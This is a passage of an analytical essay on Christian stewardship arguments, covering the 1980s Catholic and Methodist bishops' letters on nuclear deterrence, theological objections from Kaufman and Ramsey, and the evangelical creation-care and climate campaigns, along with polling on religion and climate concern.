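If almost any use of nuclear weapons would be wrong, it is hard to justify threatening to use them. The bishops raised this problem themselves and asked the Reagan administration what it planned. William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote to them in January 1983 that the United States did not target the Soviet civilian population "as such". But they learned that the American war plan listed 60 military targets inside Moscow, and officials conceded that a large exchange aimed at military targets would kill about as many people as deliberate attacks on cities. The bishops concluded that not intending to kill civilians was not enough, and they thought it perverse to excuse a weapon that "unintentionally" killed a million people who happened to live near a target.

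The bishops nevertheless accepted deterrence, following Pope John Paul II. In June 1982 he had told the United Nations that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided that it was a step towards disarmament and not an end in itself. The bishops wanted both to prevent nuclear war and to protect the freedom and independence of nations, including small ones that a stronger neighbour might otherwise dominate.

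The bishops accepted nuclear deterrence only on strict conditions. A country could keep nuclear weapons only to stop others from using theirs, which ruled out plans to fight and "prevail" in a long nuclear war. It could have enough to deter but must not seek superiority, and it had to judge every new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely. The bishops also called for a verifiable halt to new weapons on both sides, deep cuts and a complete ban on tests, and they urged NATO to move towards a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

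The bishops approved the letter by 238 votes to 9, according to the United States Catholic Conference (1983), but they acknowledged in it that some of them rejected deterrence. Those bishops objected that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament, and feared that others would use a conditional approval to defend an arms build-up. The bishops also wrote that the ban on killing the innocent bound every Catholic, but that people of good will could differ over their judgement on the first use of nuclear weapons, because it applied moral principles to a specific case.

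### The Methodist refusal

The Catholic letter inspired the Methodist bishops to write their own. They heard two days of testimony from theologians, scientists, military experts, members of Congress and administration officials, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Bishops Prepare Anti-Nuke Letter*. Bishop C. P. Minnick, who co-chaired the project, hoped to rouse the church against "the greatest threat to human survival today".

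The Methodist bishops called their 1986 letter *In Defense of Creation*. The *Los Angeles Times* described the draft they discussed in November 1985 in *Methodist Bishops’ Nuclear Denunciation Goes Beyond Stand of Catholics*. The draft contained the line "The Creation itself is under attack" and the charge that governments were denying God's sovereignty. Bishop William Grove praised it for pointing to human stewardship of all creation and added, "To hold the creation of God hostage to human systems is blasphemy."

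Grove's remark applies stewardship to deterrence more directly than any other in this debate, because it condemns threatening to use nuclear weapons as well as using them. A steward who wires his master's house with explosives to frighten off burglars has done something he had no right to do, even if no burglar ever comes. By the same reasoning, a government that puts the earth at risk by relying on its enemy's good sense violates its duty as a steward even while deterrence works.

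The Methodist draft gave a different reason, however. It said that any moral case for deterrence, "even as an interim ethic, has been undermined by the unrelenting arms escalation". This is very close to John Paul II's test. He had allowed deterrence as a step towards disarmament, and the Methodists observed that the superpowers were moving away from it. They also argued from just-war rules that any nuclear war would violate discrimination and proportionality, although they held that nuclear weapons had made just-war theory obsolete. In April 1986 the bishops adopted the final text, which calls deterrence "a position that cannot receive the church's blessing", as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Methodist Bishops’ Letter on Peace Will Be Read at Services on Sunday*.

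The Methodists emphasised creation more partly because the science had changed. In December 1983, seven months after the Catholic letter, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and chills the earth. In its *Book of Resolutions*, the United Methodist Church describes the Methodist letter as a warning that nuclear winter could cause "the extinction of life on the planet". But in the summer of 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the cooling would be milder and that human extinction was vanishingly unlikely. Later models have revived the fear of a famine that would kill billions, though not everyone. The just-war case against nuclear weapons never depended on extinction, since a war that destroyed a few cities would be wrong by the same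 rules. Such scientific revisions are a bigger problem for a case based on defending creation.

In practice the two groups wanted much the same policies. Both supported a two-sided freeze, a test ban, deep cuts and no first use. The Methodists also opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's proposed shield against missiles, and their draft condemned particular weapons on both sides, from the American MX to the Soviet SS-18. But the Methodists did not ask the United States to disarm alone, as the blog Political Theology points out, and neither did the Catholics. The Methodists thought the nuclear powers could keep their weapons for a strictly limited time while reducing them together in agreed stages, under what their bishops called an "ethic of reciprocity". Under either letter, the United States would have kept some missiles for years, and they would presumably have continued to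 deter attack.

The two groups of bishops disagreed over whether a church could approve of nuclear deterrence, which both wanted to end gradually. Their shared belief about creation could not settle this, because a steward who must keep the world from destruction cannot learn from Genesis whether the threat of retaliation makes war less likely or only feeds the arms race. He also has to decide whether the freedom of nations may be weighed against the risk. The Catholics thought it could be, while Grove's remark implies that no political system is worth that risk.

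### Kaufman's objection to divine sovereignty

Gordon Kaufman, a Mennonite theologian at Harvard, thought the usual Christian idea of God was part of the nuclear danger. In *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985) he argued that nuclear weapons had made it possible for humans to end their own history, a prospect the biblical writers had never considered. They had imagined the end of the world as God's act and part of his plan, whereas humans could cause a nuclear end without intending it, and without any redemption to follow.

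Kaufman thought belief in God's sovereignty led people to evade the nuclear danger in one of two ways. Some American fundamentalists expected a nuclear war to fulfil biblical prophecy, and to them resisting it could look like resisting God. Many more believers assumed that God would not let it happen. *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On* compares this second belief to recent post-apocalyptic dramas, which console audiences with the thought that something of human value will always survive. Kaufman held that humans alone would determine what became of the species, and that such consolation keeps them from facing the danger and taking full responsibility for it.

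Kaufman therefore proposed to rebuild the concept of God. He replaced the ruler above the world who might intervene with a symbol that unites the natural and historical forces that create and sustain human life. To serve God is to cooperate with those forces. Like the powerless God of Jonas's myth, Kaufman's God will not rescue anyone. But Jonas's God can still be wronged, whereas it is hard to see how a symbol could own the earth or hold a steward to account. Kaufman's theology is a poor foundation for the stewardship argument because it makes humans fully responsible but leaves no one for them to answer to.

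The Catholic bishops' 1983 letter had already offered one reply to Kaufman. They wrote that God respects human freedom and "does not solve our problems but sustains us" as people take responsibility for his work of creation. They also quoted John Paul II's statement at Hiroshima that humanity could now survive only through a conscious choice and a deliberate policy. They evidently believed in providence but did not expect it to replace diplomacy. Some supporters of the Methodist bishops even saw trust in God as a reason to give up nuclear weapons. *Evangelists Of Shalom* (Sojourners, 1986) interpreted the Methodist letter as a call to put faith in the God of creation instead of in weapons. On that view, those who rely on deterrence have a false sense of security.

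Other defenders of providence deny that God and humans divide responsibility between them, with whatever God does leaving less for humans to do. Aquinas taught that God acts through human choices, as he does through natural causes, and that those choices remain fully human. William Placher, a Presbyterian theologian, argued in *The Domestication of Transcendence* (1996) that the idea of competition between divine and human action dates largely from the seventeenth century, when theologians began to treat God as one cause among others.

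This seems to me to answer Kaufman's theological argument well but his psychological one only in part, since a doctrine may be consistent with responsibility and still make people complacent. The former Catholic who told Wygnanski that God would never permit extinction shows that the view Kaufman criticized is a real one. But Kaufman offered no evidence that believers in providence worried less about the bomb than others did, and hundreds of bishops who believed in providence had just written at length against nuclear war.

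### Ramsey and survival as the highest good

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist who taught ethics at Princeton, attacked the Methodist bishops' letter on different grounds. In *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism*, Ramsey (1988) compared it at length with the Catholic one and traced the gaps in its moral argument, and what he considered its utopian politics, to bad theology. His main demand, as the title suggests, was that the bishops choose between pacifism and just war, though they hoped to go beyond both. They could either reject every nuclear weapon and accept the consequences, or explain which weapons a state may keep and what it may aim them at.

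Stanley Hauerwas, a pacifist theologian, wrote the epilogue to Ramsey's book. *The Hauerwas Theses*, from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, relates that he rejected the letter as firmly as Ramsey did, though a pacifist might have been expected to welcome it. He also rejected its claim to have gone beyond pacifism and just war. Their criticism identifies a real weakness in the letter. The bishops withheld the church's blessing from deterrence but let the weapons stay for the time being, without making clear whether an officer in a missile silo should remain at his post.

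Ramsey had also long denied that human survival is the highest good. Some geneticists feared that harmful mutations would build up until the species died out, and they wanted to control human breeding to prevent it. Ramsey replied in *Fabricated Man* (1970) that Jews and Christians expect the world to end and are under no absolute command to ensure that anyone like us comes after us. He held that they must care for future generations by decent means, but have not failed God if those means don't work.

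A good reason not to make survival the supreme value is that it could justify almost anything. If nothing matters more than the survival of the species, a government may threaten to kill a hundred million civilians whenever the threat makes extinction less likely. The Catholic bishops ruled this out when they said that people must not intend evil "even to save our own lives or the lives of those we love". Not all the Methodists rested their case on survival either. John Warman, a retired bishop, wanted the letter to focus more on Jesus, because "No one can imagine Jesus using the nuclear weapon."

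Ramsey's position seriously challenges step three of the stewardship argument if that step means a duty to keep humanity going. It does little to weaken the modest version, which only forbids humans to end humankind, because Ramsey was writing about a slow decline that nobody would have chosen.

### What the letters changed

The best evidence that the letters changed opinion concerns the Catholic one. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, pointed out in 1985 that the share of American Catholics who thought the country spent too much on arms had risen from about a third to just over half in the year after the letter, while Protestant opinion had barely moved. The comparison with Protestants makes the letter a plausible cause. But the survey measured views on military spending, not on creation or deterrence, and a one-year rise does not show a lasting change.

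The church's regional conferences overwhelmingly endorsed the Methodist letter, and ministers read it aloud at nearly all of the 400 United Methodist churches in Southern California and Hawaii. FrontPage Magazine, a conservative outlet hostile to the letter, says people largely ignored it. Neither report shows what churchgoers thought of the letter.

Neither letter had much visible effect on policy. The Catholic bishops got the White House to put its targeting policy in writing, but the United States deployed the MX missile later in 1986, and NATO has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The superpowers agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershing II that the Methodists had condemned, but there is no good evidence that the bishops caused the agreement.

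### Catholic teaching on deterrence now

The bishops' 1983 acceptance of nuclear deterrence depended on progress towards disarmament, and Catholic leaders gradually lost confidence in that progress. In *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace* (1993), the National Conference of Catholic Bishops called the elimination of nuclear weapons a policy goal as well as a moral ideal. *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1998), by a group of American bishops who belonged to the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi USA, went further and judged that the legitimacy granted in 1983 was "now lacking". These bishops did not speak for the whole conference. On the 1983 letter's thirtieth anniversary, the Jesuit magazine *America* similarly complained that the nuclear powers had turned a temporary expedient into an institution. It also recalled that Pope Benedict XVI had called reliance on nuclear arms "completely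 fallacious" in 2006.

Pope Francis abandoned the conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence. In 2022 he reaffirmed that the use of nuclear weapons and "their mere possession" are immoral. American faith groups quoted those words to President Biden in a letter published by the Church of the Brethren. The Holy See had by then ratified the 2017 treaty that bans the weapons. Pope Leo XIV has kept this position. He writes that "it is not atomic weapons that generate peace, but disarmament" in the foreword to a collection of his talks on peace, quoted in *Pope Leo, His Church Splintered by Schism, Doubles Down on Anti-War Crusade* (Hoffman, 2026). He appealed again for nuclear disarmament in September, according to RTP's *Papa apela ao desarmamento nuclear* (2026). His encyclical of May 2026, better known for its call to "disarm" AI, preserves a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense",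 as United Methodist Insight reports.

The popes thus now hold roughly the position the Methodists took in 1986, and for much the same reason. They concluded that nuclear deterrence, which they had tolerated as a temporary policy, had become permanent, rather than finding a new meaning in Genesis. How far this binds Catholics is less clear, because papal messages and forewords carry less authority than the Catechism, the church's official summary of its doctrine. The Catechism of 1992 expresses "strong moral reservations" about deterrence but does not condemn possessing nuclear weapons. A Catholic who serves on a nuclear submarine can still find some support in the Catechism, though much less in what recent popes have said.

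The Methodists have hardened their position too. In their *Book of Resolutions* they now hold that possessing nuclear weapons "can no longer be tolerated, even as a temporary expedient", a stricter stance than the ethic of reciprocity, and they support the ban treaty. In 2009 their bishops issued a successor to the 1986 letter. The UM News article *Council of Bishops Adopt God’s Renewed Creation* presents it as an update for a new time. The bishops name three threats to creation: poverty and disease, environmental degradation, and nuclear and other weapons.

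## The evangelical creation-care and climate movement

Evangelicals have no bishops to speak for them on the environment as the Catholic and Methodist bishops spoke on nuclear weapons. *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (Bean and Teles, 2015) explains that an evangelical leader's authority depends on keeping a large following and a reputation for sound belief. Anyone who wants to commit evangelicals to a cause therefore has to collect signatures. Creation-care organisers published declarations with long lists of signatories, and their opponents responded with lists of their own.

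### The 1994 declaration

The movement began with Bible study. In 1977 Calvin DeWitt, a professor of environmental studies, noticed that the Greek word for "world" in John 3:16 ("God so loved the world") is *kosmos*, and concluded that Christ's death mattered for all of creation. The verse goes on to speak of "whoever believes", which refers to people, so it is weak support for a doctrine about the rest of creation. But DeWitt found other texts, and from 1979 he ran the Au Sable Institute in Michigan, where a few dozen evangelical leaders met each year to study what the Bible says about creation. The evangelical magazine Christianity Today traces much of the later movement to those meetings.

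The push for evangelicals to organise on the environment came from outside evangelicalism. Around 1990, Carl Sagan, one of the scientists behind the theory of nuclear winter, and other scientists asked religious communities for help with the environment. According to Christianity Today's *Environmental Statement*, this appeal led to the National Religious Partnership for the Environment. Catholics, Jews and the older Protestant denominations already had national bodies that could join it. Evangelicals had no obvious counterpart, so the Partnership's founders invited Ron Sider, president of Evangelicals for Social Action, and others to create one. The result was the Evangelical Environmental Network (EEN), founded in 1993.

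The next year the EEN released its Evangelical Declaration on the Care of Creation, signed by nearly 150 people, including the theologian J. I. Packer and at least 17 presidents of colleges and seminaries. The text, which the network publishes as *On the Care of Creation*, opens with Psalm 24:1 and treats environmental damage as a sin to confess. It lists seven "degradations", from deforestation and the loss of species to the alteration of the atmosphere. The signers wrote that humans caused them by forgetting that the earth is God's and that they are creatures with limits, and called the result "a perverted stewardship, a patchwork of garden and wasteland". They took their hope from Colossians 1, where God reconciles all things to himself through Christ. They expected God to restore nature as well as save souls, and gave this as a reason to start restoring nature now.

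The declaration's signers called poverty both a cause and a consequence of damage to the earth, and said that misusing the earth unjustly denies God's bounty to other human beings, "both now and in the future". For DeWeese, only God has a complaint against a bad steward, but the signers' charge of injustice seems to give one to the people who go without as well. Their complaint is that they will inherit a poorer earth, though, and the signers did not consider whether anyone will be there to inherit it. The declaration fully supports the first two steps of the stewardship argument, on God's ownership and human trusteeship, but adds no support for the third, on the continuance of humankind.

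Calvin Beisner, an evangelical writer on economics, attacked the declaration's factual claims before it appeared. *World*, a conservative Christian magazine, had obtained a draft and printed his long critique in late 1993. He argued that the earth was yielding more grain per person than forty years earlier, and that species were probably dying out no faster than they had for thousands of years. Sider replied that the declaration was never meant as a scientific document, though he thought the scientists agreed with him. Stan LeQuire, then the EEN's director, went further in 1996. "All the warnings from scientists could be proven wrong tomorrow," he told *Christianity Today*, and the network would carry on as before.

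LeQuire's answer supports ordinary care of the land, since a tenant should not foul the property even if the damage turns out to be slight. But a duty to prevent a catastrophe depends on there being a real danger of one, so the answer cannot support that duty. When the network turned to climate change, it could no longer be so indifferent to the science.

### Noah's ark in Congress

The EEN's first political campaign defended the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which Republicans in Congress wanted to rewrite. On 31 January 1996 its leaders held a press conference in Washington with a live Florida panther and announced a million-dollar campaign that included public service announcements in 18 states (Religion News Service, 1996). DeWitt called the Act "the Noah's ark of our day", and a full-page advertisement in a congressional newspaper showed Noah at the prow. Peter Illyn, who ran a smaller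 group called Christians for Environmental Stewardship, compared extinctions to "bouncing checks in the trust fund that God called us to manage".

The campaigners applied the story of Noah's ark only to animals, and they seem not to have noticed that it also supports guarding against human extinction. Noah took breeding pairs aboard, so the story is about the survival of kinds, and his own kind was among those he saved. A believer who thinks the story obliges humans to keep the panther in existence has some reason to think it obliges them to keep humans in existence too.

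Their evangelical critics mostly objected to the cost. Richard Land, who headed the Southern Baptists' public policy agency, called the Act "an unmitigated disaster" that trampled on property rights. P. J. Hill, an economist at Wheaton College, wanted to protect threatened species but thought everyone should pay for it, not only the people whose land the animals lived on.

The Endangered Species Act survived, and in *Remembering the Cougar* (2016), its memoir of the campaign, the Evangelical Environmental Network recalls that secular activists credited it with saving the Act. Bean and Teles are more cautious about the network's influence, since Congress voted largely along the usual lines. They think the network and its funders wrongly concluded from the campaign that a few well-known evangelicals on television could sway legislation. Opponents of the Act had never organised against the network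 as opponents of a climate law would.

### From fuel-efficient cars to a climate law

Jim Ball, who became the EEN's director in 2000, named climate change the most important environmental problem. By his account, most evangelicals came to creation care through their own experience of nature and only later took an interest in policy. This made climate change an awkward subject for them, because they could see how their choices affected a threatened animal but not how they affected the climate. The network's 2002 campaign, "What Would Jesus Drive?", tied the problem to a purchase that nearly every American household makes, asking Christians to treat choosing a fuel-efficient car as part of following Christ.

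The movement's argument was also shifting towards harm to people. According to the environmental magazine Grist, the *Oxford Declaration on Global Warming*, also from 2002, said that loving one's neighbour must include helping the poor, whom droughts, storms and rising seas would hurt most. This gave evangelicals who cared little about wildlife a reason to worry about climate change.

Secular environmentalists wanted evangelical support because they hoped to pass a climate law after the 2008 election and knew they would need Republican votes. Richard Cizik, the chief lobbyist of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), had taken up the cause in 2002. In 2004 he told the Los Angeles Times, in *Faith-Based Stance on Environment*, that evangelicals were "the Republican party's base" and that the party would take note if they came to see climate change as important. The Hewlett Foundation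 and other donors paid the EEN to find out whether he was right.

The network launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative in Washington on 8 February 2006 with the statement *Climate Change: An Evangelical Call to Action*. Its 86 signers included the megachurch pastor and best-selling author Rick Warren, the president of the aid agency World Vision and the national commander of the Salvation Army. The list in the German translation, Institut für Ethik & Werte's *Climate Change* (2022), also includes 39 heads of colleges and seminaries. All of them signed as individuals, not on behalf of their institutions.

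They made four claims: that humans were changing the climate, that the consequences would be grave and fall hardest on the poor, that Christian morality required a response, and that governments, businesses, churches and individuals had to start acting at once. They asked for a federal law to cut carbon dioxide emissions across the whole economy, but endorsed no particular bill. They preferred cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits within the limit. They also wanted poor people to get help adapting to the warming already on its way. The EEN had about half a million dollars to advertise the statement in *The New York Times*, on Fox News and on Christian radio, according to Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition* (2006).

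For the third claim, the signers first argued that the world belongs to God, so "any damage that we do to God's world is an offense against God himself". They also cited Christ's commands to love one's neighbour and to treat "the least of these" as one would treat him. Finally, they appealed to stewardship, a task they took from Genesis 1:26–28 and said humans were failing at. That passage contains the command to subdue the earth, and the signers did not explain the verb "subdue", so DeWeese's complaint that Christian environmentalists avoid the hard verses applies to them too.

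Most of the urgency comes from love of neighbour. The signers warned that a warming climate could kill millions of people by the end of the century, mainly in poor countries, and they mentioned the harm to other creatures only in a parenthetical sentence. In 1994 the harm to other creatures had received more emphasis than the harm to people. The signers also mentioned later generations, because the oceans warm slowly and a coal plant may run for fifty years, so present pollution would affect "our children and grandchildren". Llewellyn and Khalid take a much longer view, in which stewards answer for every generation until the Day of Resurrection. The signers did not need to look that far ahead, because millions of deaths justify a carbon limit whether or not God wants the human race to continue. Deaths on that scale are also far short of an existential risk as Bostrom defines it.

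The signers took the opposite view from LeQuire on evidence. They wrote that religious claims about climate change were relevant only if the change was real and mainly man-made, so everything depended on the science, and that they had hesitated to speak until they were more certain of it. This was honest, but it is almost the reverse of precaution, which means acting against a serious harm before it is certain. Their opponents could also see from it that disputing the science would undermine the religious claims.

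### The National Association of Evangelicals and Richard Cizik

Opponents had organised before the launch. In January 2006, 22 leaders wrote to the NAE's president urging the association to take no official position on climate change. They included Land, Charles Colson of Prison Fellowship, and James Dobson of Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian broadcaster and lobby. They said that evangelicals disagreed about the cause, severity and remedy of climate change, and they denied that love for God and respect for his creation obliged anyone to take a side. Cizik had signed the climate statement but removed his name "to display an accommodating spirit" to those who did not yet accept the science. Another signer, Bishop Wellington Boone, joined the opponents and endorsed their published reply.

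The NAE linked about fifty denominations and had named creation care among its public duties in 2004. It stayed neutral on climate change, although 34 members of its board or executive committee had signed the statement. Cizik kept speaking, and in March 2007 Dobson, Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council and 23 others wrote to the board asking it to silence him or let him go, but the board kept him. None of them belonged to the NAE, according to Christianity Today's *Dobson, Others Seek Ouster of NAE Vice President* (2007), which quotes their complaint about a "relentless campaign" on global warming. They also accused Cizik of drawing attention away from "the great moral issues of our time", as quoted in Christianity Today's *Climate Change Is Here to Stay* (2007).

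Cizik lost his job the following year over remarks about same-sex unions. In a radio interview on 2 December 2008, mostly about the environment, he said he was "shifting" on same-sex unions and believed in civil unions. He resigned eight days later, as Christianity Today's *Richard Cizik Resigns from the National Association of Evangelicals* (2008) reported. Leith Anderson, by then the NAE's president, told Christianity Today in *NAE President Leith Anderson on Richard Cizik’s Resignation* (2008) that the trouble "was not the part about the environment". Anderson had an interest in saying so, but he had also signed the 2006 climate statement and defended Cizik against Dobson. He said the new complaints came from the NAE's own members, whereas the 2007 letter had come from outsiders.

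In Bean and Teles's chronology, Cizik had to resign because of his remark about civil unions. Their introduction says he had to resign after leading the climate effort, which makes the connection sound closer than it was. The climate dispute probably still hurt him by making him a divisive figure before he gave the interview. Perkins treated the two matters as one and warned that Christians who walk through "the green door of environmentalism" risk losing their sense of direction.

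The National Association of Evangelicals continued to support creation care. In a later resolution, it encouraged Christians to press governments to put "moral imperatives above political expediency" on environmental destruction and "potential climate change". The word "potential" accommodated members who doubted that the climate was changing.

### The Southern Baptists in 2008 and 2010

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, did not belong to the NAE. In a resolution at its 2007 meeting, it accepted that the planet was warming but doubted that humans were the main cause and rejected limits on carbon dioxide. Yet the resolution, reproduced in *Southern Baptist Convention 2007 Annual Meeting* (Kummer, 2007), also says that God calls Christians to "caring stewardship and dominion over the earth".

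In March 2008 Jonathan Merritt, a young Southern Baptist writer, published *A Southern Baptist Declaration on the Environment and Climate Change*. Its signers included his father James, a former president of the Convention, and Frank Page, the president at the time. According to Phillips (2009), in *Getting into Hot Water*, they called their denomination's engagement with these issues "too timid" and took much of their language from the 2006 climate statement. Merritt later recalled that shortly before the launch a research fellow at Land's agency called with a warning, supposedly from Land, that Land would email every Southern Baptist to challenge Merritt's right to speak for them. This is Merritt's account alone. The signers spoke only for themselves, and the 2007 resolution remained the Convention's position.

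Two years later the Convention passed a stronger statement on the limits of dominion than any the EEN had published. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers and releasing millions of gallons of oil. In a resolution on the spill that June, the Southern Baptist Convention (2010) declared that human dominion "is not unlimited, as though we were gods and not creatures", and concluded that all industries must answer to higher standards than profit. It said God had assigned humans "a dominion of stewardship and protection" over natural resources for the sake of future generations, and asked the authorities to make sure that government and industry were "not again caught without planning for such possibilities".

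This is close to the fifth step of the stewardship argument, which moves from a duty not to breach a trust to a duty to reduce the risk of breaching it. Nobody had meant the rig to explode, but the delegates held that the people in charge should have prepared for it. They traced the failure to something like pride as Riedener reads it in Aquinas, the creature's wish to rule as God does. But the resolution does not mention climate change, and the same body had refused carbon limits three years before. The oil on Louisiana's beaches was plain to see, and there was a company to blame for it. The delegates demanded precautions against a second spill after living through the first, but there would be no such chance to learn from a catastrophe that ended civilization.

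Russell Moore, a seminary dean who had helped to get the resolution passed, thought the spill could galvanize conservative evangelicals as the Supreme Court's abortion decision had in 1973 (The Rural Blog, 2010). A month earlier, Moore (2010) had written that people exercise dominion both by using creation and by conserving it "for the generations who will come after". No such mobilization followed. A climate bill that the House of Representatives had passed in 2009 died in the Senate in July 2010, and in 2015 Bean and Teles judged that climate scepticism had become more deeply rooted in evangelical identity.

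### Explanations of the split

McCammack, in *Hot Damned America*, rightly describes the two camps' positions as irreconcilable, but they differed more over facts and policies than over the idea of stewardship. Phillips, a Southern Baptist theologian who sided with the sceptics, compared the camps' statements and found the same three claims in nearly all of them: humans hold the earth as stewards, sin has corrupted their stewardship, and Christians must consider the poor. The texts support his finding. Both camps also weighed costs against benefits, but one counted the harm that warming would do, while the other counted what emission cuts would cost poor countries that lacked clean water and electricity. Beisner did have theological objections, about the curse that God lays on the ground in Genesis 3.

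Bean and Teles attribute the defeat to the movement's lack of what they call mobilized power, a base of supporters who cared enough to fight. The Evangelical Climate Initiative had convening power, the ability to bring well-known people together, but without such a base Dobson could attack Cizik without consequences. Their best evidence comes from Katharine Wilkinson, an environmental scholar who interviewed the signers and found that few would do much beyond lending their names. Andy Crouch, a *Christianity Today* columnist, described himself to her as "just part of the shimmering penumbra of signatures". At Northland, a Florida church of about 20,000 people whose senior pastor had signed, the assistant pastor in charge of creation care avoided talking about the climate for fear of driving members away.

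Bean and Teles also point to party politics. Evangelicals were a mainstay of the Republican coalition, and cap and trade threatened its business wing. The two explanations fit together less well than Bean and Teles suggest. If the threat to the coalition was enough to produce the backlash, as they say, patient work in the congregations might not have saved the campaign. Bean was running a community organising group when they wrote, and organisers tend to blame defeats on too little organising. But Mitch Hescox, Ball's successor at the EEN, explained his own side's failure the same way.

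Another common explanation is that people who expect Christ to return soon see little point in preserving the planet. Christianity Today's *Why All The Concern Over Carbon?* (2021) cites Robin Globus Veldman, a scholar of religion, as naming this expectation as one part of the resistance. Her book *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism* (2019) gives it a fairly small part. From interviews and group discussions in Georgia, she found that many evangelicals who doubted climate change felt besieged by a secular culture and heard the warnings as another attack on their faith. Christian broadcasters encouraged this interpretation. On this account, proving from scripture that the earth will last would change few minds about climate change.

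In *Fracturing Over Creation Care?*, the sociologist Danielsen (2013) studied environmental coverage in three evangelical magazines from 1984 to 2010. The coverage grew and became more polarized and more political, with moderate evangelicals moving to the left. By that measure, the movement won over some evangelicals but lost the campaign. However, magazines reflect the views of editors and leaders better than those of ordinary churchgoers, and the EEN had set out to persuade the leaders.

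### Creation care in 2026

Some evangelicals have since looked for a case that doesn't depend on settling the science. In *Hope for God's Creation*, Andrew Spencer, an ethicist who has worked in the nuclear power industry, proposes a version of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that betting on God's existence is prudent because a believer who is wrong loses little. Christianity Today's review, *Care for the Environment Is Biblical. It’s Also a Witness to Environmentalists* (2024), reports that Spencer thinks saving energy is worthwhile even if the climate projections prove mistaken. His argument is nearer to precaution than anything in the 2006 statement, but it works only for measures that cost little or pay for themselves, and Spencer is wary of sweeping state action.

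The EEN now argues mainly from the sanctity of life. On 12 February 2026 the Trump administration revoked the "endangerment finding" of 2009, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026) explain in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* that the finding had obliged the government to regulate these gases. The network's president, Jessica Moerman, replied the same day in *Endangerment Finding Repeal Threatens Sanctity of Life and American Leadership* (Evangelical Environmental Network, 2026). She said that evangelicals must oppose pollution "because it harms human life", predicted that the repeal would fail in court, and asked Congress to write a carbon law based on "conservative solutions". She also warned that Europe and China were ahead in clean technology.

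Moerman's statement does not mention Genesis, God's ownership of the earth or later generations. It is a short press release for readers who already oppose abortion, and she may have left the theology out because she could take it for granted. The Christian Reformed Church, a small denomination whose executive director had signed the 2006 statement, still uses the older language. Its *What the Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Means for Climate Justice* (2026), published in May, calls creation "a gift entrusted to our care".

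## Whether stewardship messages changed minds about climate

Creation-care organisers hoped that Christians who believed God had entrusted them with the earth would also want to stop it from warming. Most Christians hold that belief. Alper (2022) reported on a Pew Research Center survey of 10,156 American adults in *How Religion Intersects With Americans’ Views on the Environment*. In the survey, 80% of respondents with a religion and 86% of evangelicals agreed that "God gave humans a duty to protect and care for the Earth". Yet only 34% of evangelicals called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 70% of people with no religion.

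### Why so many stewards were unconcerned

Agreeing with Pew's statement requires no action, and someone who agrees may be thinking of litter or a local river rather than climate. Few respondents connected the duty with their own behavior. Only 8% of religious Americans thought it morally wrong to drive a car with poor gas mileage, twenty years after the Evangelical Environmental Network's "What Would Jesus Drive?" campaign.

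Alper found that belief in stewardship was about equally common among Americans who were very concerned about climate change (65%) and those who were less concerned (67%). The gap was much wider on whether God gave humans the right to use the earth for their own benefit. About 75% of those who saw little or no problem agreed, compared with 45% of the very concerned. Most evangelicals (72%) accepted both statements, so they would presumably agree with DeWeese that stewardship includes dominion.

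Djupe and Burge (2023), in *Divine Attribution?*, give reasons to doubt that these figures show belief in dominion makes people indifferent to the climate. Using a 2012 survey by the Public Religion Research Institute, they found that the effects of religious beliefs depended on people's secular beliefs about what causes climate change. An experiment within the survey also showed that answers about dominion were unstable. They concluded that earlier reports of religious effects were "not wrong, but overstated".

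Party explains far more of the difference in concern about climate change than religion does. In Alper's survey, 83% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans called climate change extremely or very serious, counting independents with the party they leaned towards. Evangelical Democrats (78%) resembled other Democrats, and evangelical Republicans (17%) were slightly less concerned than other Republicans. Alper estimated that, with other factors equal, including age, education, race and income, Republicans were 54 percentage points less likely than Democrats to call the problem very serious. Evangelicals were only 5 points less likely than people with no religion, and the highly religious 10 points less likely than the least religious.

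This comparison may understate religion's influence. If an evangelical upbringing leads people to vote Republican, or if Republicans are drawn to evangelical churches, holding party constant removes part of religion's effect. Veldman, Wald and colleagues similarly argue that scholars have not recognised all the ways that white evangelicals' place in the Republican coalition affects their views on climate.

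But the views of historically Black Protestants make it hard to attribute evangelicals' lower concern about climate change to beliefs about Genesis or the end times. Members of these churches were as likely as evangelicals to believe in a duty of care (86%) and about as likely to believe in a right to use the earth (79% against 80%). They were more likely to think that humanity is living in the end times (76% against 63%). Yet 68% of them called climate change extremely or very serious, twice the evangelical figure. Most Black Protestants vote Democratic, but they also differ from white evangelicals in income, where they live and much else, so party may not be the whole explanation.

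Americans who believed they were living in the end times were somewhat less likely to see climate change as a serious problem. Among them, 51% called it extremely or very serious, compared with 62% of those who did not hold that belief. The figure was 40% among those who also expected the world to get worse until Jesus returns. When Pew asked people who saw little or no problem why, evangelicals cited God's control of the climate more often than others did. Of all evangelicals, 29% gave that reason, 34% said that the world had bigger problems, and 15% said that climate change was not happening.

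### Two decades of advocacy

*The Greening of Christianity?* (Konisky, 2017) used Gallup's annual polls on the environment to test whether Christians had become more concerned about it. According to Newswise, the study covered 1990 to 2015, which includes most of the campaigns by evangelicals, Catholics and the older Protestant churches. The political scientist David Konisky found little evidence that concern had grown. On many measures it had fallen, among Catholics as well as Protestants and regardless of how devout they were. Religion News Service pointed out that Gallup designed its questions for Americans in general and that Konisky could not separate one Protestant denomination from another. He could therefore have missed a change within a small group, such as younger evangelicals.

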